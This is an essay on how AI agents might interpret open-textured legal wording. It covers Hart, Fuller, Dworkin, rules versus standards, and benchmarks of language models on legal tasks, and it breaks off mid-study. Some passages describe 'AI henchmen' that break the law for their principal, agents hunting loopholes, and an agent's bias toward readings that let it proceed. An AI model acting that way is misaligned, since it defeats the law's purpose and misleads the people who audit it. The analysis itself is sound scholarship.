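# How AI agents should interpret open-textured legal rules and standards

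## Why can legal wording never settle every case in advance?

Legal interpretation means deciding what a legal text requires in a particular case. Judges do it when they apply a statute to a dispute, and so does anyone who signs a lease, fills in a tax return or wonders whether a parking sign covers Sundays. Some legal terms, such as "reasonable" or "good faith", are general on purpose, and people eventually have to apply even the plainest nouns to objects the drafters never thought of.

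AI agents now also have to apply general legal wording to particular cases. An AI agent is a system that pursues a goal by taking actions, such as buying, negotiating or filing, with limited supervision. If its designers want it to obey the law, it needs a way to interpret that wording even in cases where nobody has written down the answer. Philosophers of language and of law have explained why legal wording leaves such gaps, though they disagree about how fundamental the gaps are.

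### Open texture

The philosopher Friedrich Waismann named this problem "open texture" in his 1945 paper "Verifiability". He was arguing against a crude form of verificationism, the doctrine that a statement means whatever observations would establish it. In his example, a man says there is a cat next door and checks by looking at it, patting it and making it purr. If the animal later grows to a gigantic size or comes back to life after dying, the way English speakers use "cat" does not settle whether it is an extraordinary cat or a new species. Words that look exact have the same weakness. Waismann's contemporaries could define gold by the lines of its spectrum, but a substance might turn up that passed every chemical test for gold and also gave off a new kind of radiation.

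Shapiro and Roberts (2019), in *Open Texture and Analyticity*, draw a definition from these examples: a word has open texture if there could be an object for which neither the word's established use nor the facts about the world determine whether the word applies. However carefully someone defines such a word, some possible case remains undecided. Ordinary use relies on assumptions, such as that cats do not swell to the size of houses, and when one of them fails, it is often unclear whether the word still applies.

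Many philosophers would exempt "gold" from open texture. They think that words for natural kinds refer to a structure that science can discover, whatever speakers believe at the time. The exemption does not help lawyers much, because legal texts are mostly about cars, houses, sales and promises, and science will not discover what a vehicle really is. In *Wittgenstein and Waismann's open texture*, Ben-Yami (2025) traces the idea of open texture back to Wittgenstein and makes the more awkward criticism that Waismann does not properly separate points about meaning from points about knowledge. Legal philosophers have also argued over this distinction between a question that has no answer and one whose answer we cannot find.

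### No vehicles in the park

*Positivism and the Separation of Law and Morals* (Hart, 1958) gave legal philosophy its standard example, a rule that forbids taking a vehicle into a public park. The rule plainly covers automobiles, but it is unclear whether it covers bicycles, roller skates, toy automobiles or aeroplanes. Hart argued that a general word must have a core of standard instances that nobody doubts, or people could not use it to tell one another what to do. The word also has a penumbra of debatable cases, which share some features with the standard instances and lack others.

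Deduction does not help in the penumbra. "No vehicles may enter; roller skates are vehicles; so roller skates may not enter" is a valid argument, and the whole dispute is about its second premise. The skates do not arrive with a label on them. Somebody has to decide and take responsibility for the consequences, and Hart allowed that such a decision could be sound without being logically conclusive. (Lon Fuller went for the core instead. As Frederick Schauer retells the exchange, he asked about a military truck that patriots want to mount in the park as a war memorial.)

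The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Law and Language* discusses a real English case of this sort, Garner v Burr (1951). It was an offence to use a vehicle on a road without pneumatic tyres. Lawrence Burr put iron wheels on his chicken coop and pulled it down the road behind his tractor. The magistrates acquitted him, apparently because they did not think a chicken coop was a vehicle, but the appeal court reversed the decision. The Lord Chief Justice reasoned that Parliament wanted, among other things, to protect road surfaces, and that iron tyres were liable to damage them. Everybody involved spoke English well, and the Lord Chief Justice had the dictionary definition in front of him, so a better dictionary would not have ended the disagreement.

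In *The Concept of Law* (1961), in the chapter *Formalism and Rule-Scepticism*, Hart adopted the term "open texture" and argued that lawmakers cannot solve the problem by writing longer rules, because they have two handicaps. The first is ignorance of fact. A legislature could provide for every case beforehand only if the world had a finite number of features and we knew every way they could combine, which we don't. The second is indeterminacy of aim, which follows from the first. When the authorities ban vehicles from a park, they have cars, buses and motorcycles in mind, and have decided that peace in the park is worth excluding those. But they haven't decided whether it is worth disappointing a child with an electric toy car, because the question never came up.

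Indeterminacy of aim is the harder of the two problems for an interpreter. If the drafters merely expressed themselves badly, an interpreter can try to find out what they wanted. But if they had not yet decided what they wanted in a case like the toy car, there is no intention to discover, and whoever rules on the case makes the aim more definite than it was.

Canons of interpretation, the standard maxims lawyers use for reading texts, reduce the doubt but don't remove it, because they also consist of general words that need interpreting. On Hart's account, a decision-maker can treat the plain case much like a precedent and ask whether the new case resembles it closely enough in the respects that matter. A legislature can also try to fix the meaning by choosing features of the plain case and declaring them necessary and sufficient. This makes the rule more predictable, but it decides the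 case of the toy car before anybody has thought about toy cars, which Hart described as settling the issue "in advance, but also in the dark".

Hart thought open texture was a good thing on the whole because, as Bix (1991) points out in *H. L. A. Hart and the "Open Texture" of Language*, it leaves room for a sensible reading in situations that lawmakers did not foresee. That is a claim about good policy, whereas Waismann's was about language, and a reader can accept either one without the other. Schauer (2011), in *On the Open Texture of Law*, rejects the further claim that law is by its nature more open than the language it is written in, so that every legal rule is liable to give way to exceptions nobody listed. If he is right, nothing in the nature of law guarantees that an official may reopen a plain case because the result looks bad. Some legal systems may allow this and others may not,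 so a careful reader would have to find out whether the system in question does.

### Vagueness, ambiguity and delegation

Lawyers often use "vague" for any wording that leaves them in doubt. It pays to be stricter, because the remedies differ.

A vague term has borderline cases. Dworkin (1978), in *No Right Answer?*, imagined a statute that invalidates contracts signed by middle-aged people. A 39-year-old signatory might or might not count as middle-aged. The legislature can remove most of this vagueness by specifying ages in numbers.

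Drafters cannot remove open texture by specifying a number, because nobody knows beforehand where the gap will appear. Shapiro and Roberts quote the philosopher Simon Blackburn's example of a statute that gives some right to a child's "mother". Such a statute would once have caused hardly any trouble, but medicine has since made it possible for one woman to supply the egg, a second to carry the foetus and a third to bring up the child. A legislature can choose one of the three, or coin terms such as "gestational mother", but the new terms are open-textured too.

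Wording is ambiguous when it has two or more distinct meanings, each of which may be precise. In the English case of Raffles v Wichelhaus (1864), the parties had agreed on a cargo of cotton to arrive from Bombay on a ship called the Peerless, but two ships had that name, one sailing in October and the other in December. Evidence of what the parties meant might have helped, but a more precise definition of "ship" would not have.

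Lawmakers also deliberately leave some questions open and delegate them to others. Hart's examples are a duty on an industry to charge only a "fair rate" or to provide "safe systems" of work. The legislature knows it cannot foresee the relevant differences between industries, so it lets an administrative body fill in the content after an inquiry. It may instead require "reasonable" care and leave individuals to weigh the competing considerations, subject to correction by a court. These norms are standards, whose content is mostly settled when they are applied, whereas lawmakers mostly fix the conditions of a rule, such as a speed limit, in advance. Even a standard has plain cases. Nobody would call a rate fair if it were so high that it held the public to ransom for a vital service. In other cases, an interpreter first needs to know whom the lawmaker chose to decide.

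### Do hard cases have right answers?

Hart thought that a judge deciding a case in the penumbra has to make a choice. Ronald Dworkin, Hart's successor at Oxford, thought this gave up too early on finding an answer in the law. Suppose a legislature enacts that "sacrilegious contracts shall henceforth be invalid". Tom and Tim sign a contract on a Sunday, and Tom sues to enforce it. The community is divided on whether signing on a Sunday makes a contract sacrilegious, and so are the legislators, few of whom had considered the point when they voted. Dworkin argued that there may still be a right answer as to whether Tom's contract is valid.

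He began with the way legal concepts work. A judge has a duty to enforce a contract that is valid and a duty to refuse to enforce one that is not. Lawyers treat "not valid" as the plain negation of "valid". They could have had a third category, such as "inchoate" contracts that a judge may choose whether to enforce, but they do not talk or argue as if they had one.

Dworkin's main argument is that a vague word such as "sacrilegious" does not necessarily make the law indeterminate, because a statute's effect also depends on the principles that fix what vague words do when a legislature uses them. A lawyer might argue that "sacrilegious" covers only what a majority of the legislators had in mind. She might instead argue for the reading that best serves the statute's political justification, which is the approach Dworkin preferred. Or she might take the conservative line that a vague statute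 changes the law only as far as the indisputable core of its language, in which case the Sunday contract stands. Lawyers may disagree about which approach is correct, but Dworkin thought a question can have a right answer even if nobody can prove it, such as whether Richard III murdered the princes. He thought questions with no right answer were extremely rare in a mature legal system.

Dworkin shows that a vague word alone does not prove that the law has a gap. It is less clear that something always fills any gap the word leaves. That would require one of the competing approaches to statutes to be correct whether or not courts have adopted it, which a follower of Hart will deny. Dworkin also concedes in a footnote that a person told to treat a contract as not sacrilegious unless it is true that it is sacrilegious may still be unsure whether it is true. This uncertainty matters a good deal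 in practice.

An agent will often be unsure what the law requires whether Hart or Dworkin is right, but the two views imply different kinds of doubt. If Dworkin is right, a doubtful point of law resembles a doubtful point of history, and more research should bring the agent closer to an answer that already binds its principal, the person or organisation on whose behalf it acts. If Hart is right, research in the penumbra eventually stops helping, and what remains is a choice between competing interests. It is then fair to ask whether purchasing software should make that choice. On Hart's view, an estimate that an act in the penumbra is "70 per cent likely to be lawful" can only be a forecast of what some official will decide.

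### Agents that read the text

For a long time, software did not face this problem. Scholars of automated compliance imagined programmers translating a small number of legal constraints into formal code before the system was switched on, often because they assumed that computers could not cope with open-textured language. Programmers still had to interpret the law to write the code, and the code then fixed their interpretation in advance, with the drawback that Hart described. Language models read the statute itself. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe et al., 2025) points out that they can also look up case law and detect when the law changes. Whoever or whatever applies the rule must therefore again decide cases like the toy car.

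They propose using that ability to build "law-following AI", agents designed to refuse illegal orders and illegal means even when a principal instructs or tempts them otherwise. In high-stakes settings, they think the law should require this design. "AI henchmen", by contrast, would serve their principal loyally and break the law whenever that is advantageous. The proposal gives most weight to central parts of criminal law, constitutional law and basic tort law, and it allows an agent to run some legal risk rather than demanding perfect obedience to every law. The case for it is strongest where agents exercise government power. O'Keefe and a co-author themselves raise the objection that the law imposes duties on persons, and software is not a person. Saying "AIs should follow the law" is therefore at present a bit like saying "cows should follow the law", because there is no law for either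 to follow.

O'Keefe (2025), in *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?*, compares two ways to apply the law to AI agents. The first is a legal fiction in which an agent "violates" the law if a human who did the same thing would have violated it. This needs no new legal category, and legislators have already moved towards it. Kolt, Caputo and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI*, cite statutes in California and New York that refer to AI conduct that would be a crime such as extortion or theft if a human committed it. The second is to impose real duties on agents without giving them rights. O'Keefe prefers this, mainly because the comparison with humans will become harder to apply. An agent can copy itself, deal with hundreds of people at once or erase its own memory, and a jury would struggle to say whether a human who did those things had acted illegally. The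 choice makes little difference to interpretation, though, because a designer can aim for compliance with a rule whether or not it binds the software, and the wording is just as open either way. The fiction does add the question of what the human equivalent of an agent's act would be.

The harder problem for an agent is that it has to decide what the law requires before it acts. Kolt and colleagues accept that the law will inevitably be an incomplete guide in some situations, and they suggest adapting lawyers' methods of interpretation to those. But a judge uses these methods afterwards, with the facts in evidence, two sides arguing and the authority to settle the matter. An agent usually has no court to consult and nobody putting the other side's case. People face the same problem. Hart observed that someone who must take reasonable care has to meet the standard before it has an official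 definition, and may learn only later, from a court, that he fell short.

### Forty air conditioners

Suppose a hotel owner needs 40 new air conditioners and gives the job to an AI agent. The owner is the agent's principal, and the software company that deploys the agent and sets its standing instructions is the operator. The agent collects prices from suppliers' websites, negotiates with several suppliers, places the order, and inspects the delivered units using photographs and test readings from the hotel's staff.

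An AI agent buying air conditioners for a hotel encounters unsettled wording from the start. Computer-misuse laws forbid access "without authorization", and one supplier's terms of use prohibit "automated" collection of prices from its site. When negotiating, the agent may have to act in "good faith" towards suppliers and avoid any "material" misstatement, while a duty of "loyalty" may require it to put the hotel owner's interests ahead of its own operator's. The winning supplier promises "reasonable efforts" to deliver "promptly". The order is for 40 "units", but in a split system a unit could be the indoor box alone or the indoor and outdoor boxes together. The goods must be of "merchantable" or "satisfactory" quality, depending on the country. When they arrive, three of them rattle at night, and the agent has to work out whether that is a "substantial" defect and how long the hotel's "reasonable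 time" to reject them lasts.

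## How do rules and standards divide the work between lawmaker and agent?

The law gives the hotel a "reasonable time" to reject three rattling air conditioners, and the hotel's agent has to work out how long that is. If the legislature had written a rule instead, such as "14 days", the agent would only have to count the days.

In *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), the legal economist Louis Kaplow distinguished rules from standards only by whether the law gets its content before people act or afterwards in court.

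Most provisions get some of their content when they are written and some when they are applied. A statute might allow "14 days, or longer if the buyer could not reasonably have found the defect sooner", which works as a rule for obvious faults and as a standard for hidden ones. A provision can also become more rule-like without any change in its wording. Once appeal courts have decided a few dozen disputes about late rejection of machinery, a lawyer can tell a client fairly precisely how long a "reasonable time" is. Even "14 days" leaves some questions open, such as whether the period starts when the machinery arrives or when an engineer first switches it on.

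The 14-day rule will sometimes give the wrong result. Suppose its purpose is to let sellers treat a sale as final once the buyer has had a fair chance to inspect the goods. If the units rattle only at full power, and the first hot night comes on day 20, the hotel loses its right to reject them before it has had that chance. Here the rule is over-inclusive, because it applies to a case outside its purpose. It is also under-inclusive, because a buyer who hears the rattle on the first night can keep using the units for nearly two weeks and still send them back.

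Kaplow thought it was a confusion to blame this on rules as such. Kaplow (2012), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, again separates how finely a law distinguishes cases from when it does so. A legislature could allow 14 days for visible defects, 60 days for defects that appear only in use and a whole summer for cooling equipment. A court applying "reasonable time" could be as crude as the 14-day rule if it looked only at the calendar. Rules do tend to be cruder in practice, because the legislature has to work out every refinement beforehand, including those for cases that never come up. But comparing a crude rule with a subtle standard partly means comparing simple law with complicated law.

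### The break-even point

Rules usually take more work to make, because lawmakers have to investigate the subject and settle the details. Standards usually take more work to use, because everyone who wants to comply has to determine what they require, and a court may have to do it again. Which takes less work overall therefore depends on how often the question comes up.

Let R be the cost of making the rule and r the cost of applying it once, and let S and s be the same costs for the standard. After N applications, the rule has cost R + rN and the standard has cost S + sN. If R is greater than S and s is greater than r, the rule is cheaper once

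N > (R − S) / (s − r)

Suppose it costs $100,000 to research and enact a rule with well-chosen deadlines for rejecting goods, and $10,000 to enact a standard that allows a "reasonable time". A lawyer charges $50 to check a date against the rule and $500 to advise a buyer on the standard. The rule costs $90,000 more to make but saves $450 each time it is applied, so it breaks even at 200 applications. A legislature should therefore write a rule for a common commercial problem and use a standard for a rare one.

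If an AI agent can give equally good advice on the standard for $60, the difference per application shrinks to $10 and the break-even point rises to 9,000. A legislature that expects the question to come up 5,000 times should now choose the standard, though it would have chosen the rule when only lawyers gave advice. Cheaper interpretation therefore favors writing less precise laws and leaving more of the work to whoever has to follow them. *Rules, Standards, and the Era of Computation*, a Law & Liberty essay by a co-author of the article "Law's Algorithm", makes a version of this argument, that better legal search and prediction reduce the disadvantage of standards.

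But the conclusion also depends on the other terms in the formula. Agents may also increase N. If they make buying so easy that the question comes up a million times, the rule is cheaper by about $9.9 million even at the lower price of advice. The public pays R once, while buyers and sellers pay s every time, so a legislature that looks only at its own budget will write too many standards. An operator with thousands of agents can avoid paying s thousands of times by writing its own rule. It can decide once that 14 days is a reasonable time and put that into its agents' standing instructions.

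### Tailored commands

Casey and Niblett (2015), in *The Death of Rules and Standards*, predict instead that the same kind of technology will lead both forms of law to give way to a third, the "micro-directive". Lawmakers would set a complex goal, and machines would translate it into a vast catalogue of simple commands covering every possible situation. The hotel's agent would receive a message that it has until 6 p.m. on 9 August to reject these three units, and would never have to read the words "reasonable time". Casey and Niblett claim that such commands would be as clear as a rule and as well fitted to the case as a standard, without the drawbacks of either.

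In the formula, the first prediction is about a fall in s and this one is mainly about a fall in R. Suppose that advice on the standard still costs $60, but software has cut the cost of writing the detailed deadlines from $100,000 to $12,000. The break-even point then returns to 200. Kaplow's analysis does not imply that either cost will fall further than the other, and Law & Liberty's essayist expects a mixture of "computable standards" and "dynamic rules".

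A more serious problem with the catalogue than its price is that a machine cannot translate a goal lawmakers have not settled, so Hart's point about the toy car applies here too. To compute the deadline for a rattling air conditioner, the machine needs weights for the seller's interest in a final sale and the hotel's interest in quiet rooms. A legislature that writes "reasonable time" has usually not set those weights. A defender of micro-directives could answer that the legislature should have to state them, but then R would no longer be small. The machine could instead infer the weights from past judgments, which would work for cases similar to the old ones. In a new kind of case, the people who built the system would be choosing the content of the law, probably without noticing.

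### Sixty-one judges and GPT-5

Testing either prediction directly would require observing what legislatures enact as interpretation becomes cheaper. Experiments with language models can test the narrower assumption that cheap advice is also good advice. In the invented example, suppose the agent misjudges "reasonable time" once in 20 cases and each mistake costs $2,000. This adds $100 to the average cost of applying the standard and lowers the break-even point from 9,000 to about 820. But if the agent's mistakes with the rule also add $100 per case on average, the break-even point returns to 9,000. So we need to know how well models apply each kind of norm.

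In *Law Matters*, the best-known comparison of rules and standards, Klerman and Spamann (2022) gave 61 US federal judges realistic materials about an invented car accident and 50 minutes to decide which state's law applied. Some judges decided as a court would in Wyoming, where a rule selects the law of the place of the accident. Others decided as a court would in South Dakota, where a standard selects the law of the state with the "most significant relationship" to the dispute. Klerman and Spamann also switched the place of the accident and the parties' shared home state between Kansas and Nebraska, and varied which party seemed more sympathetic.

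Klerman and Spamann found at best weak evidence that the law affected judges' decisions or that the rule constrained judges more than the standard did, although their earlier draft (Klerman and Spamann 2021) had claimed "stronger evidence" for the second effect. They also noted in that draft that many judges awarded full compensation even where the law seemed to require a cap on damages. In a later summary, *Law Matters Less Than We Thought* (Spamann and Klerman 2023), they add that judges who were supposed to apply the standard tended to follow the place-of-accident rule instead.

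Eric Posner and Shivam Saran then gave the case to GPT-5 in *Silicon Formalism: Rules, Standards, and Judge AI*. The Czech technology magazine Computertrends reports in *AI jako soudce* that GPT-5 reached the legally correct outcome in 100% of its decisions and the judges in 52% of theirs. Like the judges, GPT-5 did not favour the more sympathetic party. Posner and Saran's earlier paper, *Judge AI* (2025), similarly found that precedent swayed GPT-4o in a war-crimes appeal but sympathy did not.

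The 100% figure needs careful interpretation, because what counts as "correct" is obvious under Wyoming's rule but much less so under South Dakota's standard. A French report, *OpenAI GPT-5 surpasse les juges fédéraux dans une expérience de raisonnement juridique*, explains that the researchers kept the original experiment's assumption that South Dakota's standard requires a court to apply the law of the state where both parties live. That may well be the best reading of the doctrine, but it gives the standard a single right answer that depends on one fact, so here the standard works almost like a rule. The result shows that GPT-5 can find the accepted reading of a standard when there is one. The experiment did not test cases in which competent lawyers would weigh the connections to each state differently.

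Posner and Saran are also cautious about the comparison. Computertrends reports their point that a standard leaves judges some discretion, so apparent inconsistency may come from a deliberate effort to avoid a morally or socially wrong result. They regard this apparent weakness as a strength. University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes an April 2026 lecture in which Posner noted that law students apply the law as rigidly as the models do, and asked, "Would you want law students to be judges?"

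This defence of the judges is stronger for South Dakota than for Wyoming, whose rule depends on where the car crashed and leaves little to a judge's discretion. Spamann and Klerman found decisions less predictable than they had expected, even under seemingly clear rules, and Posner said in the lecture that the judges had occasionally made factual or legal errors. Unlike a judge, a purchasing agent has no authority to depart from the accepted reading of a sales statute because the outcome seems harsh, so GPT-5's rigidity would be a smaller fault in an agent than in a judge.

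For standards with an accepted reading, then, a good answer may already cost much less than it used to, at least with a strong model. Scores varied widely by model. Gemini 3 Pro also scored 100% and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 92%, but o4-mini scored 79%, Llama 4 Maverick 75%, and GPT-4.1 and Llama 4 Scout only 50%. All of these models date from 2025. A model would score 50% by applying the law of the place of the accident in both states, so the weakest models may not have distinguished the rule from the standard at all.

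### Five hundred pages of rules

Some very precise rules are still hard for people or machines to apply. In *Bye-bye, Bluebook?*, Dahl and Martínez (2026) tested language models on the *Bluebook*, a manual of more than 500 pages that tells American lawyers how to format citations. Few legal norms look less like the standard "reasonable". For example, when another signal word comes before "e.g.", one rule requires an italic comma before "e.g." and an ordinary comma after it.

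Dahl and Martínez assembled 2,058 questions from legal-writing textbooks and footnotes in the *Harvard Law Review*. In 914 of them, the model received complete and accurate details of a source and had to write the whole citation. The rest asked for one missing piece. They tested six models that were current in mid-2026: GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash, Grok 4.5, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Flash. On average, the models got 42.6% of the full citations right, after weighting for how often lawyers cite each type of source. Claude Opus 5 did best with 51.3% and DeepSeek V4 Flash worst with 22.7%. These runs used standard mode, without extended reasoning. Turning on medium-level reasoning for GPT-5.6 Sol raised its score only from 42.2% to 47.5%.

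Under the strict marking, one missing italic made a citation wrong. GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored 25.3% on law-review citations, and ignoring typeface would have raised this to 64.5%. But some errors would mislead a reader. One answer, citing a 1909 decision, treated Kentucky's Court of Appeals as a lower court when it was then the state's highest. Another invented a reference for an unpublished case. Dahl and Martínez say that errors this serious were rare.

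They also entered an OpenAI model in the citation tests that five law reviews use to choose student editors. They used o3, except on one exam where they had to switch to GPT-5, so these results are older than the benchmark figures. At four of the five journals, the model scored below every student who won a place. At one school with 291 applicants, it ranked 131st, ahead of more than half the field, but only the top 58 got in.

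Current models do much better on other legal tests. Vals AI's *LegalBench Leaderboard and Methodology* (2026) ranked Claude Fable 5 first on 1 October, with 88.56% on LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks. That score is not directly comparable with Dahl and Martínez's results, because most LegalBench tasks require a short answer, while a *Bluebook* citation has to match character for character. Dahl and Martínez also tested none of the leaderboard's top three models, and a stronger model might narrow the gap. Still, their results are a good reason not to assume that an agent will apply precise law without mistakes. An intricate rule also has error costs, which reduce the advantage of settling it in advance in the break-even calculation.

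When Dahl and Martínez supplied the rules along with the question, accuracy rose to only 63.1%, so failing to memorise the manual was not the models' only problem. They reached up to 85.5% by leaving the formatting to a conventional program. In their best system, a model first sorts the details of a source into labelled fields, such as the parties' names, the court and the year, and the program then applies the formatting rules the same way every time.

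Like a small version of Casey and Niblett's catalogue, the system identifies the situation and looks up the exact command for it. It works because people had already written out the rules in full, and because a year or a page number is usually easy to recognise. A similar program for rejecting air conditioners would need the date on which the hotel should have noticed the rattle, and the agent would have to apply a standard to determine that date.

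## Should an agent follow a rule's wording or its purpose?

A restaurant owner puts up a sign saying "No Dogs Permitted" because unruly pets have been disturbing the customers. A blind man then comes in with a well-trained guide dog, and another customer brings a badly behaved monkey. No word on the sign is vague here, since a guide dog is plainly a dog and a monkey plainly isn't. But the wording keeps out the guide dog and admits the monkey, while the purpose does the reverse. If an AI agent takes the restaurant's bookings, it needs to know which of the two to follow. (In many countries a disability law would let the guide dog in whatever the sign said. The monkey has no such help.)

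Lawyers had this argument long before there were AI agents, mostly about what judges should do with statutes.

### Textualists and purposivists

Textualists apply a legal text according to what its words conveyed to a competent reader. The US Supreme Court justice Antonin Scalia and the lexicographer Bryan Garner set out the method in their book *Reading Law* (2012). Textualists look for evidence about language, such as how people used a word when the legislature enacted the statute, the grammar of the sentence, and where else the word appears in the statute. They also consider purpose. As *Are We All Textualists Now?* (2026) points out, Scalia called a text's evident purpose "an essential element of context that gives meaning to its words". But he and Garner wanted interpreters to find that purpose in the text itself, state it as concretely as possible, and let it contradict the words only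 if the drafters had made an obvious slip.

The best reason for these limits is that statutes are often awkward compromises, as Manning (2006) argues in *What Divides Textualists from Purposivists?*. Suppose consumer groups wanted buyers to have 30 days to return faulty goods, manufacturers wanted seven, and the legislature settled on 14. A court that accepts a return on day 20, because the law's purpose is to protect consumers, gives the consumer groups something they failed to win in the legislature. Legislators can strike such bargains only if they can trust courts not to go beyond the wording.

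Purposivists interpret a legal text to serve the aim for which lawmakers made it. The classic American version comes from Henry Hart (not H. L. A. Hart, who devised the "no vehicles in the park" example) and Albert Sacks, who taught at Harvard in the 1950s. They told judges to presume that legislators were "reasonable persons pursuing reasonable purposes reasonably", work out what problem the legislature was trying to solve, and choose the reading that best solves it from among those the words will bear. To do this, judges can consider the state of the law before the statute, the events that prompted it, the legislature's debates and reports, and the practical results of each reading. Purposivists argue that lawmakers can't foresee every situation, so an interpreter who mechanically applies their words to one they never imagined may defeat their aims.

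Aharon Barak, a former president of Israel's Supreme Court, extended the approach to contracts, wills and constitutions in *Purposive Interpretation in Law* (2005). On his account, a text's language limits the meanings it can have, and the interpreter uses its purpose to choose among them. Purpose includes both what the author actually wanted and what a text of that kind ought to achieve in a legal system with certain basic values. For a will, what the author wanted matters most.

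Textualism and purposivism have much in common. The Congressional Research Service (2018) describes both as attempts to respect legislative supremacy, and notes that judges of either kind use many of the same tools. Some commentators now think the difference is mainly one of degree. Manning disagrees, because textualists still give priority to evidence about how a reasonable person uses words, while purposivists give priority to evidence about how a reasonable person solves problems. In the restaurant example, the usual meaning of "dog" counts against admitting the guide dog, while the reasons restaurants put up such signs count in favour of it.

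### The truck and the sleeping passenger

H. L. A. Hart thought that the words of the rule against vehicles in the park were enough to settle the plain cases. Fuller (1958), in *Positivism and Fidelity to Law*, replied that an ordinary car is an easy case only because every plausible purpose of the rule would exclude it. A noisy car has to stay out whether the authorities wanted to keep the park quiet or to protect people strolling there, so nobody notices that they have thought about purpose. Fuller then imagined patriots who want to put a truck in perfect working order on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial, and other citizens who consider it an eyesore and invoke the ban. He asked whether Hart would put this truck in the core of "vehicle" or in its penumbra.

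Fuller's next example was a statute that imposes a five-dollar fine for sleeping in a railway station. The police arrest two men. One is a passenger who was waiting for a delayed train at 3 a.m., sitting upright and gently snoring. The other had settled down for the night with a blanket and pillow but had not yet fallen asleep. Fuller asked whether a judge who fined the man with the blanket and released the passenger would be unfaithful to the law. He suggested that "sleep" in this statute might mean something like spreading oneself out to spend the night.

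Schauer (2008), in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, considers the station a better example than the truck. Someone could argue that a truck fixed to a pedestal is no longer a vehicle, so the wording doesn't forbid it and doesn't conflict with the rule's purpose. The passenger, however, was asleep in any ordinary sense of the word. Schauer also uses the truck example to argue against Fuller. If the patriots had wanted to plant a bed of poppies, nobody would have thought of the vehicle rule. The truck is a puzzle only because "vehicle" means something before anyone asks about purpose. So Fuller has shown that the wording can give a bad answer, but not that we must know the purpose before it can give any answer.

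Fuller is also more persuasive about the passenger than about the man with the blanket. Releasing the passenger spares someone lawmakers probably never wanted to punish. Fining the other man punishes him for sleeping when he was awake, and he could not have learned from the statute that he was committing an offence.

A New York court had to choose between wording and purpose in *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889). Elmer Palmer murdered his grandfather, who had left him property in his will. Judge Earl, writing for the majority, conceded that the state's statute on wills, which made no exception for murderers, literally gave Palmer the property, but the court refused to let him have it. Judge Gray dissented, arguing that the statute listed the ways to alter or revoke a will and thereby ruled out any others. Schauer stresses that the two judges agreed about the plain meaning and disagreed only about whether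 to follow it. Manning's argument has little force here because legislators probably didn't bargain over whether murderers should inherit. It would have much more force if the dispute had been about how many witnesses a will needs.

### Following the wording

A developer could instruct an agent to follow the wording of the law. The main advantage is that other people can check whether it did. An auditor can compare the statute with a record of the agent's actions without agreeing with the agent about what the legislature intended.

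Checking is not always that simple, though. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a 1964 ban on job discrimination because of "sex" protects gay and transgender employees. Justices Gorsuch and Alito both claimed to be following the text, but they disagreed, as *Faces of Formalism* describes. Gorsuch held that the plain meaning protects these employees, even if few people in 1964 would have expected it, while Alito accused him of legislating under the pretense of interpreting the text.

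More seriously, an agent that follows only a rule's wording can look for loopholes, meaning legal ways to reach a result that lawmakers wanted to prevent. American banks have to report cash deposits of more than $10,000, which helps the authorities trace criminal money. People used to avoid the reports by making several deposits just under that amount, until Congress made it a crime in 1986 to split up deposits for this purpose. Human advisers have always looked for loopholes too, but their time is expensive. An agent can search thousands of pages of rules at little cost, so a legislature that closes loopholes one statute at a time will have trouble keeping up.

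Requiring agents to follow the law may not stop them from exploiting loopholes. *Law-Following AI* compares a competent "AI henchman" to a drug smuggler who carefully obeys traffic laws because a traffic stop could expose the drugs. Such an agent treats the law only as a source of risk to its principal. An agent that exploits loopholes might have the same attitude and still refuse every illegal order, since everything it does is legal. Whether a law-following agent may exploit loopholes therefore depends on how it interprets the law.

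### Following the purpose

Take the air-conditioner supplier whose terms of use forbid "automated" collection of prices. The hotel's agent could pay a few people online to copy the prices by hand. That complies with the wording. Whether it also complies with the purpose depends on what the purpose is:

- If the supplier wants to protect its website from overload, copying by hand is fine, because a handful of human visitors won't slow anything down.
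- If the supplier wants to stop buyers from systematically comparing its prices with its competitors', copying by hand defeats the ban just as thoroughly as software would.

Both purposes are plausible, and the supplier may have had both in mind without ranking them. Fuller's two purposes for the park rule conflict in the same way over a silent electric van. The van can come in if the rule is meant to keep the park quiet, but not if it is meant to protect people on foot.

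The agent also has to decide how generally to state the purpose. It could say that the supplier wants to prevent software from overloading its website, to protect its business, or to make money. If the purpose is to make money, even automated collection may serve it, because it could lead to an order for 40 air conditioners. The rule then no longer constrains the agent, since almost any deal makes money. This is why Scalia and Garner insisted on stating purposes concretely. But concreteness only helps to choose between a narrow and a broad version of one purpose, not between two equally concrete purposes, such as preventing overload and preventing price comparison.

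An agent working for the hotel also has a reason to prefer whichever purpose lets it proceed. This bias would be harder to spot than a biased reading of "automated", because choosing between two reasonable purposes looks like ordinary judgment.

Fuller's remark about the noisy car suggests a partial remedy. An agent can list the rule's plausible purposes and check whether they all lead to the same result in the case. If they do, it doesn't have to choose among them; otherwise, it should not claim that the rule's purpose has settled the matter.

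A developer might also have an agent use a rule's purpose only to restrict what it does. The agent would refuse to use a loophole that defeated every plausible purpose of the rule, but it would not do what the wording forbids just because it thought the purpose allowed it. This keeps most of the advantage of checking, because an auditor never has to accept "the law didn't really mean it" as a defence. It also suits a purchasing agent, which lacks the authority that the judges in *Riggs* had. But the agent would sometimes refuse foolishly. If no disability law applied, the restaurant's booking agent would turn the blind man away. The owner who wrote the sign can make an exception within minutes, but a legislature is rarely so easy to reach. A principal also loses some freedom that the law had left open, which is a reason to reserve the restriction for clear cases of evasion.

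### Guide dogs, parrots and 13 models

These instructions work only if language models can tell a rule's wording from its purpose. Nunes, Almeida and Flanagan (2026) tested this in *Evidence of Concept Mastery in Large Language Models*, using four rules: no dogs in a restaurant, no vehicles in a park, no shoes indoors and no shooting wild animals. For each rule, they described one case that violated both wording and purpose, one that violated neither, one that violated only the wording (the guide dog) and one that violated only the purpose (the monkey). People and models then rated on a seven-point scale how strongly they agreed that the person in each case had broken the rule.

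The original cases were online before the models' training ended, so the models might have memorised the usual answers. Nunes and colleagues therefore wrote new cases to match the originals, for example replacing the monkey with a squawking parrot. They compared 115 people with 240 runs each of GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini Pro and Llama 3.2 90B, all models from 2024.

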